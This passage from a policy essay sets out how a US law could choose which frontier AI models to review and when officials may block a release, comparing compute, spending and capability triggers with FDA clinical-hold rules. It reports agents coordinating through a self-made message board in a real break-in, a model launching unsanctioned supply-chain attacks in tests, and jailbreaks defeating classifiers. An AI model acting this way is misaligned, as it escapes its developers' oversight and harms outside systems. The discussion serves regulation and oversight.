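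A spending test used alone covers every model a rich company makes, including its spelling corrector. It also misses a five-person team that takes someone else's published weights and trains them to break into networks. Joining the spending test to a compute test with "and", as Anthropic does, excludes the spelling corrector and largely answers Sacks's objection, since startups are exempt while they are small. But the combination misses every model that either test would miss. Joining the tests with "or" misses fewer models but includes every one that either test wrongly covers.

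### Measured capability

A capability trigger covers a model if tests show it can do something dangerous. Some developers already work this way internally. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make a biological weapon. One way to test for that ability is to have novices attempt a simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success rates. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) also starts from capabilities strong enough to pose catastrophic risks, and uses the revenue and spending figures to identify very large developers.

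A trigger based on tested capability fits the harm best. It covers dangerous models that are efficient or specialized, and leaves out large harmless ones. Its weakness is that a developer can't be sure whether a model is covered until the model exists. The score also depends on how hard the testers try, which tools they give the model and whether the safeguards are on, so a developer that tests lazily gets a lower score and may avoid review.

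A trial with novices takes people and weeks of work, and if every developer had to run one to learn whether it needed a review, most of the burden would fall before the review began. A sensible trigger uses a quick automated screen and leaves these trials to the review itself. Automated screens are easier to build for hacking than for biology, because a computer can check whether a break-in worked.

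*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a deeper objection, that no existing measure gives a true scale of AI ability, in the way that one degree is always the same difference in temperature. A trigger doesn't need such a scale, because it only has to put the dangerous models above the line and the others below. But the objection counts against a rule such as "any model 10% more capable than the last one reviewed", because 10% of a benchmark score has no fixed meaning.

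Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed that labs set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a raw model predicts text. But a trigger based on loss would ignore much of what makes a model good at hacking because, as Kaplan points out, loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code.

### A classified line and an unpublished framework

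Executive Order 14409 selects models by capability, which is measured with a classified NSA benchmark. The benchmark tests only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Under the text in the Federal Register, developers can ask the government about a model that is still under development, and officials share their assessments "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for an answer. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks the answer is wrong can only dispute it with the government.

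*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework officials showed to companies on August 4 covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term had a clear definition, which would make the framework looser than a benchmark. "State of the art" might mean the best model in the world or the best in some specialty, and a model that qualifies in August may not qualify by November.

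A large lab with staff in Washington can phone and ask, which is harder for the smaller developers who complain of being left out. Accounts differ on who attended the August meeting. Nolan's source said that only a handful of companies were in the briefing room, while Forlini's sources also mentioned various smaller ones. Some developers also worry that customers will come to prefer models they see as "government-approved". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, made a related complaint on the public's behalf: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

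The White House hasn't explained the secrecy, and Forlini could not establish whether national security was the reason, though a security case is easy to make. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the tasks in a hacking benchmark which skills American agencies consider decisive, and some tasks may rely on unpatched flaws. Developers could also train on published questions until the scores were meaningless.

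These reasons justify keeping the test questions secret, but they are weak reasons to hide the rule. A statute can state the level in words, for example "breaks into a defended network of 50 machines without human help in at least half of ten attempts", and the agency can publish practice tasks of similar difficulty while keeping the real ones classified. Publishing the level would tell an adversary roughly how capable a model must be to worry the United States, but this drawback is small when the adversary can run its own tests on any model that is already public.

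The Act should also let a developer submit a near-final version and get a written answer within about ten working days on whether the model is covered. That answer should hold unless the model changes materially. Without this, a careful developer would still have to guess whether a published capability rule covers its model.

### Four models, three triggers

Suppose a compute trigger covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a spending trigger covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a capability trigger covers any model that passes the network test above. The four models are invented. Alder is a giant lab's flagship model. Birch is a more efficient model from another giant lab. Cedar is a hacking model that a startup made by adding a little training to another developer's open-weight model. Dogwood makes video for film studios.

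| Model | Training operations | Developer's yearly AI research | Passes the network test? | Compute trigger | Spending trigger | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 3 × 10^26 | $12 billion | Yes | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Birch | 6 × 10^25 | $9 billion | Yes | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Cedar | 4 × 10^25, nearly all by the original developer | $40 million | Yes | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
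| Dogwood | 2 × 10^26 | $3 billion | No | Catches it needlessly | Catches it needlessly | Leaves it out |

The capability trigger classifies all four correctly, partly because the example uses the test to define danger. In practice, Cedar's makers might never run the test, or might not know the law applied to them.

Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 adds Birch. It also adds Cedar if the startup has to count the original developer's training, as SB 53 requires when a developer builds on an earlier model. But that rule would also cover every other startup that adapts the same open model, including the one that writes recipes. Anthropic's combined test would exclude Cedar along with all these startups.

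A drafter can get most of the benefit by using the tests in sequence. Developers that meet the public compute and spending numbers must run the automated screen, and only models that pass the published capability line go to full review. Dogwood's developer would spend a few days on the screen and then release. For small developers, the Act could let the agency designate a particular model in writing if it has evidence that the model meets the line. Cedar's makers would have no duty to submit until they received that notice. This brings back a private letter to one company, so the notice should do nothing except start the ordinary review, with the ordinary deadline and burden of proof. (The FRONTIER Act also sorts coverage into tiers.)

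### What counts as a new release

A rule limited to a model's first release is simple, but developers keep training models after launch. Nesov guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5 with more training and not a new model. If so, a first-release rule would not have covered the strongest model Anthropic has released. Requiring review of every update would be worse, because developers constantly ship small changes and the review office could not keep up.

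The amount of extra compute is one way to separate the two. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than about a third of the original training compute. That threshold is too lenient for American purposes, because Cedar's startup used far less than a third and still produced a model that passes the network test.

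June showed another gap. Mythos 5 was in effect Fable 5 with fewer safeguards and fewer customers, so if Anthropic had opened it to everyone, the company would have created a serious new risk without any training at all. Resubmission therefore has to depend on access and safeguards as well as weights:

> A developer must submit a new version of a reviewed model if further training has materially raised its score on a listed capability test, if the developer removes or weakens a safeguard the review relied on, or if the developer offers the new version to a substantially wider group of users.

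The rule needs to define "materially" with a numerical threshold for each test. Developers can strengthen safeguards without a submission, so a developer could install something like Anthropic's classifier without waiting for a review. A developer that plans to move from a limited preview to general access can request review of both in one submission and avoid a second wait.

Better tools around an unchanged model are harder to cover. A model that fails at a task alone may succeed when it can search the web, run programs and work with copies of itself. Nolan's newsletter relays an account by two OpenAI security researchers, who say the Hugging Face break-in began when agents struggling with assigned security tasks left notes for each other. The notes grew into a message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work. No test of a single agent would have measured this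 cooperation. Reviewers can reduce the problem by testing the model with the best tools the developer has or plans to offer within six months. If the developer later launches much better tools, and the model combined with them crosses a capability line for the first time, the developer should submit the combination. A rule about the developer's releases can't cover tools that customers build, so those have to be left to monitoring.

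Nobody can recall published weights, so the capability test for an open-weight release should run with safeguards off and include some effort to train them away. The August framework exempts open weights, and Nolan reports that companies don't know whether they may still submit an open-weight model voluntarily. A drafter who keeps the exemption should at least let companies opt in.

The argument over ending the exemption is partly commercial. When the administration considered limits on open-weight models in July, Nvidia organized an open letter against them. OpenAI and Google signed within days of its publication (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*), but Anthropic did not. Castro's objection about foreign open weights also applies, since the models that most worry U.S. officials come from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. An American trigger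 could at least cover companies that host those models for American customers. Burdening only American open-weight developers would reduce the risk only as far as their models are better than the Chinese ones.

### Use inside the company

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, objects that much of the risk arises inside the company, before any release. The summer's incidents support this. The OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in to early May and to agents that were evaluating an unreleased model. A review just before launch would have started after the damage was done, and would not have happened at all if OpenAI had kept the model internal.

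Companies keep strong models to themselves. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The charts in Kaplan's post include three internal models from August, September and November, and the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out.

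Under the August framework, a model stays in a high-security environment during the 30-day window, and employees reportedly have limited access to it. But companies were told to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, and by then staff and AI agents may have worked with the model for months.

A release-only trigger covers what customers might do with a model, which is the risk that started the 2026 debate. It could also require the developer to submit a record of every serious incident during internal use, which would show reviewers how the model behaves over months of real work. But it can't address theft of the weights before launch, an accident during testing, or a model that speeds up the developer's research and never goes on sale.

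Drafters who want to cover those risks have stronger and weaker options. Hashim and colleagues report that under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal as well as external deployment. California's SB 27, introduced on December 8, would limit only one kind of internal use. It would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model above 10^25 operations. For a set period after such a developer last changes a model's weights, it could train the model, test it, run it for safety and security or serve it to customers, but not use it to automate its own AI research. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill because it might slow AI development. They have advised one of its co-sponsors.

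Either option is a large step for a narrow regime. Labs create new internal versions all the time, and a 30-day wait for each would stop ordinary research. A lighter option is to require developers to notify the agency without giving it power to block them. A developer would tell the agency when it starts using a model above the capability line for its own work, then report on it every quarter. SB 53 already requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The quarterly reports could use the three measures in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which are how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions and how the company divides its computing power.

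The agency would need a legal right to see the underlying evidence. METR had unusually deep access for its study of Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors, which is a fair concern about publication. A statute can address that concern with confidentiality rules that still let officials read everything.

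### Keeping the threshold current

Every number in a trigger will go out of date. A compute threshold has to come down as training gets more efficient, while a spending threshold has to go up as companies spend more. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Some of that went to serving customers rather than research. A footnote in Anthropic's framework adjusts a dollar amount for inflation, but that adjustment is far too small to keep up with this growth.

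The drafter's problem is to let the numbers move without letting officials cover whatever they like. In Europe the Commission can amend the AI Act's compute threshold, and the Parliament or the Council can object. Congress can't copy that arrangement, because in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not veto an agency's decision except by passing a law. In California a state department reviews SB 53's definitions each year and recommends changes, but only the legislature can make them. That gives good control over officials and is probably too slow for AI. A federal statute could delegate a limited power:

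> Once a year, the Secretary may publish a rule changing a compute or spending threshold in this Act by a factor of no more than three. The rule must state the evidence for the change and takes effect 90 days after publication. It does not apply to a model already submitted.

Two yearly reductions would lower a compute threshold from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25. That roughly keeps pace with the efficiency gain Nesov guesses for 2026, though anyone who expects faster progress will want a larger factor. The statute should set a lower limit, such as 10^24, so that a series of small changes can't extend the threshold to every startup. If the Secretary does nothing, the old numbers stay in force.

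A capability line needs different treatment, since a dangerous skill stays dangerous when training gets cheaper. One reason to raise the line is that the skill is already widely available. If attackers can download a model that breaks into the same networks, holding back another adds little protection. This reasoning works better for hacking, where defenders can patch their systems, than for biological weapons, where wide availability increases the danger. So the Act could let the Secretary raise the hacking line after a published finding that equal capability is freely available, and leave changes to the biological line to Congress.

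A relative rule, such as review for the ten most capable models, would keep the workload steady, but a dangerous model would drop out of review as soon as ten more capable ones appeared.

The NSA has to replace tasks in its classified tests as they leak or become outdated. If the new tasks are easier, more models will reach the threshold, which effectively lowers it without any rule. Before using new tasks, the agency should run them on models it has already placed above or below the threshold. If a model that used to fall below the threshold now reaches it, the agency should recalibrate the test or treat the change as a new threshold, with the published reasons and the 90 days' notice.

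## Writing the grounds for blocking and the orders that may follow

The grounds for blocking a model need to be narrower than the trigger for review, because if a statute uses the same test for both, officials can block every model they review. The trigger can be broad because a needless review delays a developer by only a few weeks, while a needless block keeps a useful product from everyone.

### The four parts of a ground

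A usable ground for blocking a release specifies a harm and how severe it must be, and requires both evidence that this release would cause it and a comparison of the model with what is already available.

The named harm should be something that a person or a model does, such as "serious help with making a biological weapon" or "breaking into defended networks without human help", rather than a topic like "cyber risk". Developers have already written some of the wording. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from only a high-level goal. A tester can check most of that, but it only describes what a model can do. A law also has to say how much damage would justify a block.

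California's SB 53 sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in mid-2026, has a similar definition but omits the words "single incident". The omission matters most for hacking, because thousands of small ransomware attacks on clinics could add up to $1 billion even if none came close alone. A drafter who wants a narrow ground can keep "single incident" and define it to include one group's connected attacks.

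Severity is easier to define in law than likelihood. Safety standards define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability that one release will cause a disaster. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls the methods for anticipating misuse immature, especially for models whose abilities depend on prompting and on the tools around them. The law should therefore rely on what testers can observe, such as how often a model succeeds at a task, and require officials to judge only whether the release would materially raise the danger.

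General alarm about AI doesn't establish that causal link. In September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but with no comparable rise in attacks. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was reporting "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. The agency blamed hacking software that attackers combined with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, and none of the weaknesses they exploited were new (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An official could have cited that rise to justify blocking the next frontier model, but blocking it would have done nothing about the open models.

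The comparison with what is already available is the hardest part to draft, because what is available changes so fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (AI Security Institute). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Open-weight models trailed the frontier in hacking by 6 to 10 months in 2025. The AI Security Institute later measured a narrower gap, but cautioned that this result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made.

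If every existing model counts in the comparison, each developer can say that its model adds only a little to the last release. Ten such releases can add up to a large increase, though nobody could have blocked any of them. At the other extreme, SB 53 disregards a model's help only if it is publicly available from a source other than AI models of this kind, so a model gets no credit for merely duplicating a rival's. A middle course is to count published weights at once, because nobody can withdraw them, and to update the list of hosted models once a year. All of a year's hosted releases would then face the same baseline.

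Put together, a cyber ground might read:

> The Secretary may restrict a release on this ground only if (1) the model, in the form and with the safeguards the developer proposes, would let a user without expert skill compromise networks that meet the published defensive standard; (2) the likely damage exceeds the threshold in this Act; and (3) the user could not do about the same with models and tools on the current baseline list.

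### Broad wording and closed lists

Many drafts instead use a broad phrase such as "national security risk" or "unreasonable risk." In each row of the table below, the last column describes a release that officials could block under the broad phrase but not under the closed wording beside it.

| Broad wording | Closed wording | A release on which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| "presents a national security risk" | "would give a person without specialist training serious help in making a biological agent able to kill more than 50 people" | A model that helps foreign engineers design better radar |
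| "poses an unreasonable risk to the public" | "would compromise networks that meet the published defensive standard, without skilled human help" | A chatbot that gives poor medical advice |
| "lacks adequate safeguards" | "has safeguards that a tester of ordinary skill can defeat within 100 hours, restoring a listed harm" | A model with one narrow jailbreak, such as Fable 5 in June |

"National security" sets no clear limit on which models officials can block, because almost any capable general model would be useful to a foreign army. "Unreasonable risk" is a better ground because it prompts officials to weigh a model's benefits, including its benefits to the people who defend networks. But the public will blame a reviewer for an attack and will never hear about a hospital that a delayed model would have protected, so reviewers will find a lot of risks unreasonable.

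Closed wording is too rigid if it forces officials to block a model that meets the ground for blocking but would do far more good than harm. The word "may" in the sample clause avoids this by leaving officials free to allow the release.

### The FDA's list

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked from a written list of grounds since 1987. A company can start testing a new drug in people 30 days after notifying the agency, unless the FDA imposes a clinical hold, which FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines as an order to delay a planned trial or suspend a running one. The rule is 21 CFR 312.42, and the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, has its current text. For a Phase 1 trial, normally a drug's first test in people, the FDA can impose a hold if it finds one of five things:

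1. The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury".
2. The doctors running it lack the necessary training and experience.
3. The brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
4. The application lacks the information needed to assess the risks.
5. The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

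The larger Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials can be blocked on one more ground, that the plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives". Separate lists of grounds cover experimental drugs given to patients outside ordinary trials, studies without adequate controls, and emergency research without informed consent.

FDA explained its choices in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*. It limited Phase 1 review to safety to remove obstacles to innovation at an early stage, and accepted that a few badly designed studies would go ahead. It chose the words "clearly deficient" to place "a substantial burden" on itself. An AI statute can copy both decisions by letting customers judge a model's quality and usefulness, and using adverbs like "clearly" only where Congress intends to place that burden on the agency.

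The same document also shows how one broad ground can reopen a closed list. Poor manufacturing is a listed reason for ending a trial but not for holding one. The FDA said that it would still hold a trial for dangerous manufacturing, because the danger would count as an "unreasonable and significant risk". An AI statute that ends its list with "or any other serious risk to public safety" would likewise let the government block a release for reasons that Congress left off the list.

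The fourth ground is also a poor model for AI. It lets the agency stop a trial for lack of information, so in practice the company has to prove its case. A drafter who wants a presumption of approval should deal with missing documents through the review clock instead.

Before imposing a hold, the FDA must try to discuss and resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. The director of the responsible division, or someone acting for the director, can issue the order by telephone. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly explain the reasons for the hold. A full written explanation must follow within 30 days. The agency first proposed 15 days but decided that might be too short. If the entire review of an AI model takes 30 days, an explanation 30 days after the block would double the wait, so the full reasons should come with the order.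 The June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the security concern, so it would not have met even the FDA's standard for an order by telephone.

Holds are fairly rare for most drugs. Of 956 cancer products whose developers applied between 2014 and 2017, the FDA put 75 on hold, or about 8%. It imposed two thirds of those holds before the first trial began, usually over safety, the starting dose, plans for raising it, or which patients could join. But according to *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management*, by 2020 about a quarter of applications to test plant-based drugs had been on hold or withdrawn at the end of their first 30 days, because of safety concerns or too little information.

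Using records from a Freedom of Information Act request, the Wall Street Journal counted 747 holds in 2022, up from an average of 557 a year from 2011 to 2016. Between 2014 and 2021, holds rose by 66% and trial applications by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%.

These figures are only a loose guide to AI. If developers kept releasing about six frontier models every three months and officials blocked 8% of them, officials would block roughly two a year. The count of formal holds also understates the FDA's influence. In guidance from 2000, the FDA wrote that discussion with the company resolves most potential holds, so many trials change without any order. This is mostly good in drug regulation, because a company in those talks knows the grounds for a hold and what the agency would have to write down if the talks failed. OpenAI knew neither in June, when officials asked it to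 limit GPT-5.6.

### Testing a cyber ground on Zero Energy

Evidence good enough to test a ground for blocking a model is rare, but there was some in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model attacks from start to finish. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute took five months to build it with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike earlier ranges, has no weak route planted for the model to find.

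GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished, and a twelfth was lost to an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

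Suppose an official cites this result to block GPT-6.2 Astra under the sample cyber ground. An objection that the model was lucky would be weak, because if the runs were independent, a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve runs. It is harder to establish how closely the runs resemble the harm in the statute.

The official has a strong case on the named harm, with two gaps. First, a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore good evidence about taking over a network from inside but weak evidence about breaking in from the internet. Real attackers often get a foothold with a stolen password, so a drafter may want the ground to cover both kinds of attack, and should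 say so in the text. Second, Zero Energy had automated controls but no security team watching. If the statute uses the word "defended", the developer's lawyers will argue that nobody was defending the network. The wording "networks that meet the published defensive standard" avoids that argument, provided the standard specifies whether a security team must be on duty.

The test proves little about severity. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that because nobody was responding to the attack, the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do real damage. The test network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The official would need other evidence to connect a compromised network with 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

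For a hosted release, the largest gap is in the causal link. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards and says the results don't reflect public use. OpenAI then launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for customers who want broader access. If the ground for blocking refers to the model "with the safeguards the developer proposes", the official has tested a version that OpenAI didn't plan to offer the public. If OpenAI had proposed to publish the weights, testing without safeguards would have been right, and the case for a hold would be nearly complete.

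The comparison depends on which model is under review. GPT-6 Astra was a large step up from GPT-5.6 Sol. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, supports this with a different set of tasks on real software and hardware. Success on the challenges graded "Hard" rose from 17% to 39%, although neither model solved one graded "Elite". GPT-6.2 Astra mainly did the same work at about 40% of the cost, so an attacker with $10,000 would get about 60 attempts instead of 23. That makes more attacks likely but doesn't make a new kind of attack possible, and the statute should specify whether it counts as a ground for blocking. The institute had not yet run other developers' models on Zero Energy, so the official couldn't say what Anthropic's or Google's would have added.

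A model's failure on a test is also weak evidence that it is safe. The institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or better prompting. So the Act should not treat failure on one range as proof that a ground for blocking can't apply.

### How safeguards and jailbreaks should count

The simplest rule is to judge each version of a model as the developer will offer it. GPT-6.2 Astra came in two versions, one for the public and a more permissive one for approved security users in Daybreak. Reviewers would test the public version with its safeguards on. For the permissive version, they would look mainly at how OpenAI chooses and monitors its customers. They should also check whether OpenAI can detect customers who resell their access, because the NCSC reports that attackers are buying access from illegal resellers, and vetting customers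 offers little protection if resale goes unnoticed.

A jailbreak should count toward a block to the extent that it makes a listed harm possible again. A rule that any jailbreak justifies a block would stop nearly every release, as Anthropic warned in June. According to Anthropic's tests, the June jailbreak of Fable 5 produced nothing that weaker models couldn't match, so it would not have met the sample ground. Reviewers should also record how much skill and time a jailbreak takes, whether it works on many requests or only one, and how quickly the developer can detect and fix it.

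A classifier that blocks more than 99% of attempts, like Anthropic's June classifier, can still fail against an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an automated attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A high block rate is reassuring only if the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account, so reviewers should test the whole system and not the classifier alone.

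### A range of orders

A finding that a ground applies is of no use without an order to go with it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, raises this problem with the Great American AI Act, under which auditors assess whether a developer's safeguards are adequate but it isn't clear what happens if they are not. The opposite mistake is to give officials only one order, a complete stop, because they will then either use it too often or be afraid to use it at all. The expiry periods in this table are suggestions:

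| Order | What it does | Where it fits | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Allows the release with named safeguards | A specific fix would deal with most of the risk | 6 months |
| Staged release | Lets vetted defenders in first | Hacking, where time to patch helps | 45 days |
| Hosted access only | Lets customers use the model but holds back the weights | The safeguards work only while the developer runs the model | 12 months |
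| Time-limited hold | Stops the release while testers settle a named question | The evidence is serious and a short test could resolve it | 14 days |
| Refusal | Stops the release in every form | No condition or delay would be enough | 12 months |
| Emergency order | Restricts a model already on the market | New evidence appears after release | 7 days |

Of the possible orders, staged release is the one companies already use voluntarily. In August, OpenAI delayed Astra because of its hacking ability and a few days later gave vetted defenders a more permissive version of an older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber (Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026)). The head start is meant to give defenders time to find and patch flaws. But nobody can vaccinate a population in 45 days, so staging the release of a model that helps with pathogens would mostly postpone the harm.

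The Astra delay also shows where a time-limited hold fits. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's Critical level, but it hadn't established that it had. Under a presumption of approval, this uncertainty should never be grounds for refusal, because it applies to most capable models before they are properly tested. It might justify a fourteen-day hold for one test named in the order, after which officials either make the finding needed to block the model or allow its release.

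The difference between releasing a model's weights and hosting it justifies an order that withholds the weights but allows hosted access. The Zero Energy evidence would support this order much better than a refusal. The order would fall heavily on developers whose whole business is open weights, but keeping the White House exemption for them would prevent it from applying where it would do the most good.

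An emergency order should be signed, give reasons and expire soon, like any use of emergency power. It should also rest on evidence that is new since the review. Otherwise, officials who lost the argument before release will make it again a week later. For the other limits, a drug rule, 21 CFR 312.44, is a fair model. It lets the FDA end a trial at once if it finds "an immediate and substantial danger to the health of individuals". Only the director of one of two named centers can do this, the company gets the chance of a hearing afterwards, and the director can reinstate the trial once new submissions remove the danger. If a model's weights are already public, an emergency order can do little more than stop the developer and large American hosts from serving the model and warn the people who run vulnerable systems.

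### The least restrictive order, and expiry

A least-restrictive-order rule makes officials choose the mildest order that would work:

> An order may restrict a release only as far as necessary to bring the risk below the level stated in the ground. It must explain why each milder order would fail.

The second sentence matters most, because an official who has to write down why conditions would fail must first consider them. The FDA often works this way. After four patients in a cancer drug trial had serious safety events, one of them fatal, the agency imposed only a partial hold. The company could enroll no new patients, but those already in the trial could keep taking the drug, according to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*. The AI equivalent would be to close one function to new customers while everyone else keeps their access.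 When a commenter on the proposed hold rule objected to halting a study with six investigators because one was unqualified, the FDA answered that it would ordinarily stop only that investigator's part. By contrast, the government's June 2026 order about hacking also took Fable 5 away from people using it to write letters.

The rule has two difficulties. First, once a model's weights are published, officials can't start with conditions and move to a stricter order if those fail. The Act should let them judge a milder order by its likely effects, without having to try it first. Second, an official who could never justify a refusal may attach five conditions to every release because each seems minor, and some will be more burdensome than they look. Anthropic's June classifier, for example, also flagged more harmless coding work. Conditions, too, should therefore require a finding that a ground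 applies, and each one should relate to that ground. A promise of staff and computing power for future government testing, such as Anthropic made while Fable 5 was off the market, would not qualify.

A drafter should depart from the FDA's approach by making blocking orders expire automatically. An FDA clinical hold has no end date. Once the company sends a complete response, the agency has 30 days to answer, but even if it misses that deadline, the trial can't resume without its permission. After a year, the FDA may move the application to inactive status. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* mentions a year-long hold on bluebird bio's gene therapy for sickle cell disease. One AI developer can match another's breakthrough within months, so a year-long hold on a model may outlast the reason for it.

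An order with an expiry date lapses on that date unless officials make the finding again, using current evidence and the current baseline. The baseline matters because a block that was reasonable in April may protect nobody in November if an open-weight model can do the same thing by then. But an order could also lapse because officials were short of staff or forgot to renew it. If the model really does help people make pathogens, that mistake would be permanent once the weights were out. A drafter can reduce this risk by requiring a warning to the Secretary and the oversight committees 60 days before any order on the biological ground expires. Making such orders permanent would be safer still, but then officials would have no reason to review them.

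### Dangers that are not on the list

One objection to a closed list is that Congress would be writing it before anyone knows what next year's models can do. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute sees hacking ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. The next dangerous ability may also emerge without anyone having trained for it.

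Loss of control is the most pressing example. On September 28 the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people then install. A ground for blocking based on what a user could do with a model wouldn't cover attacks the model carries out without being asked.

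Congress can add this danger to the list now. SB 53 already counts a model that evades its developer's control among its catastrophic risks. A federal ground might cover a model that, in realistic tests and without authorization, repeatedly attacks outside systems or disables its own monitoring. The threshold is hard to set because models behave differently in simulations than in real use, nobody has agreed on an acceptable rate of such behavior, and requiring a rate of zero might block every capable agent. It would be sensible to start with a high threshold and let the ground justify conditions, such as limits on what the agent can reach, before it justifies a refusal.

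Automated AI research is a poorer fit for any list of grounds for blocking a release. A developer can automate its research with a model it never releases, so the release does not cause the danger, and blocking it would not stop the research. The exception is a release that would give the same ability to rivals who lack it, but a drafter who takes this danger seriously should regulate internal use directly.

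That leaves the dangers nobody has thought of. The Great American AI Act would have the director of CAISI recommend changes to key definitions once a year from January 2028. Annual advice is useful for tidying definitions but slow for emergencies. Only seven months separated the first model to beat the institute's weakly defended range from the ones that beat its hardest. A faster route would let the Secretary add a ground temporarily:

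> If the Secretary finds that a covered model creates a risk that exceeds this Act's severity threshold and that no listed ground covers, the Secretary may add a temporary ground by published order. The temporary ground expires after 180 days unless Congress enacts it.

Federal drug law has included a similar power since the 1980s. The Attorney General can temporarily control a new street drug on 30 days' notice to avoid an imminent hazard, for two years with a possible third. This has let the government react to new drugs much faster than Congress could. But temporary controls can last much longer than three years. Congress repeatedly extended the 2018 control on fentanyl-related substances until a 2025 law made it permanent.

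A drafter also has to decide whether the new ground applies to the model that prompted it. Exempting that model would allow the release of the one model officials know to be dangerous, but covering it would let officials invent a ground to block a company they dislike. One compromise is to let a temporary ground support a time-limited hold or conditions on that model, and to allow a refusal only after Congress has voted. Supporters of licensing will find this too weak for a catastrophic model, and opponents of any review will object that the temporary ground is a catch-all. The severity threshold is the main difference between the temporary ground and a catch-all, so the Secretary should never be able to use the temporary power to lower that threshold.

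## What a presumption of approval means: who must prove what

A closed list limits the reasons for blocking a release, but in many hard cases, such as Astra's in August, nobody will be able to tell whether a listed ground applies. A presumption of approval decides such cases in favor of release. But people use the phrase for three different rules:

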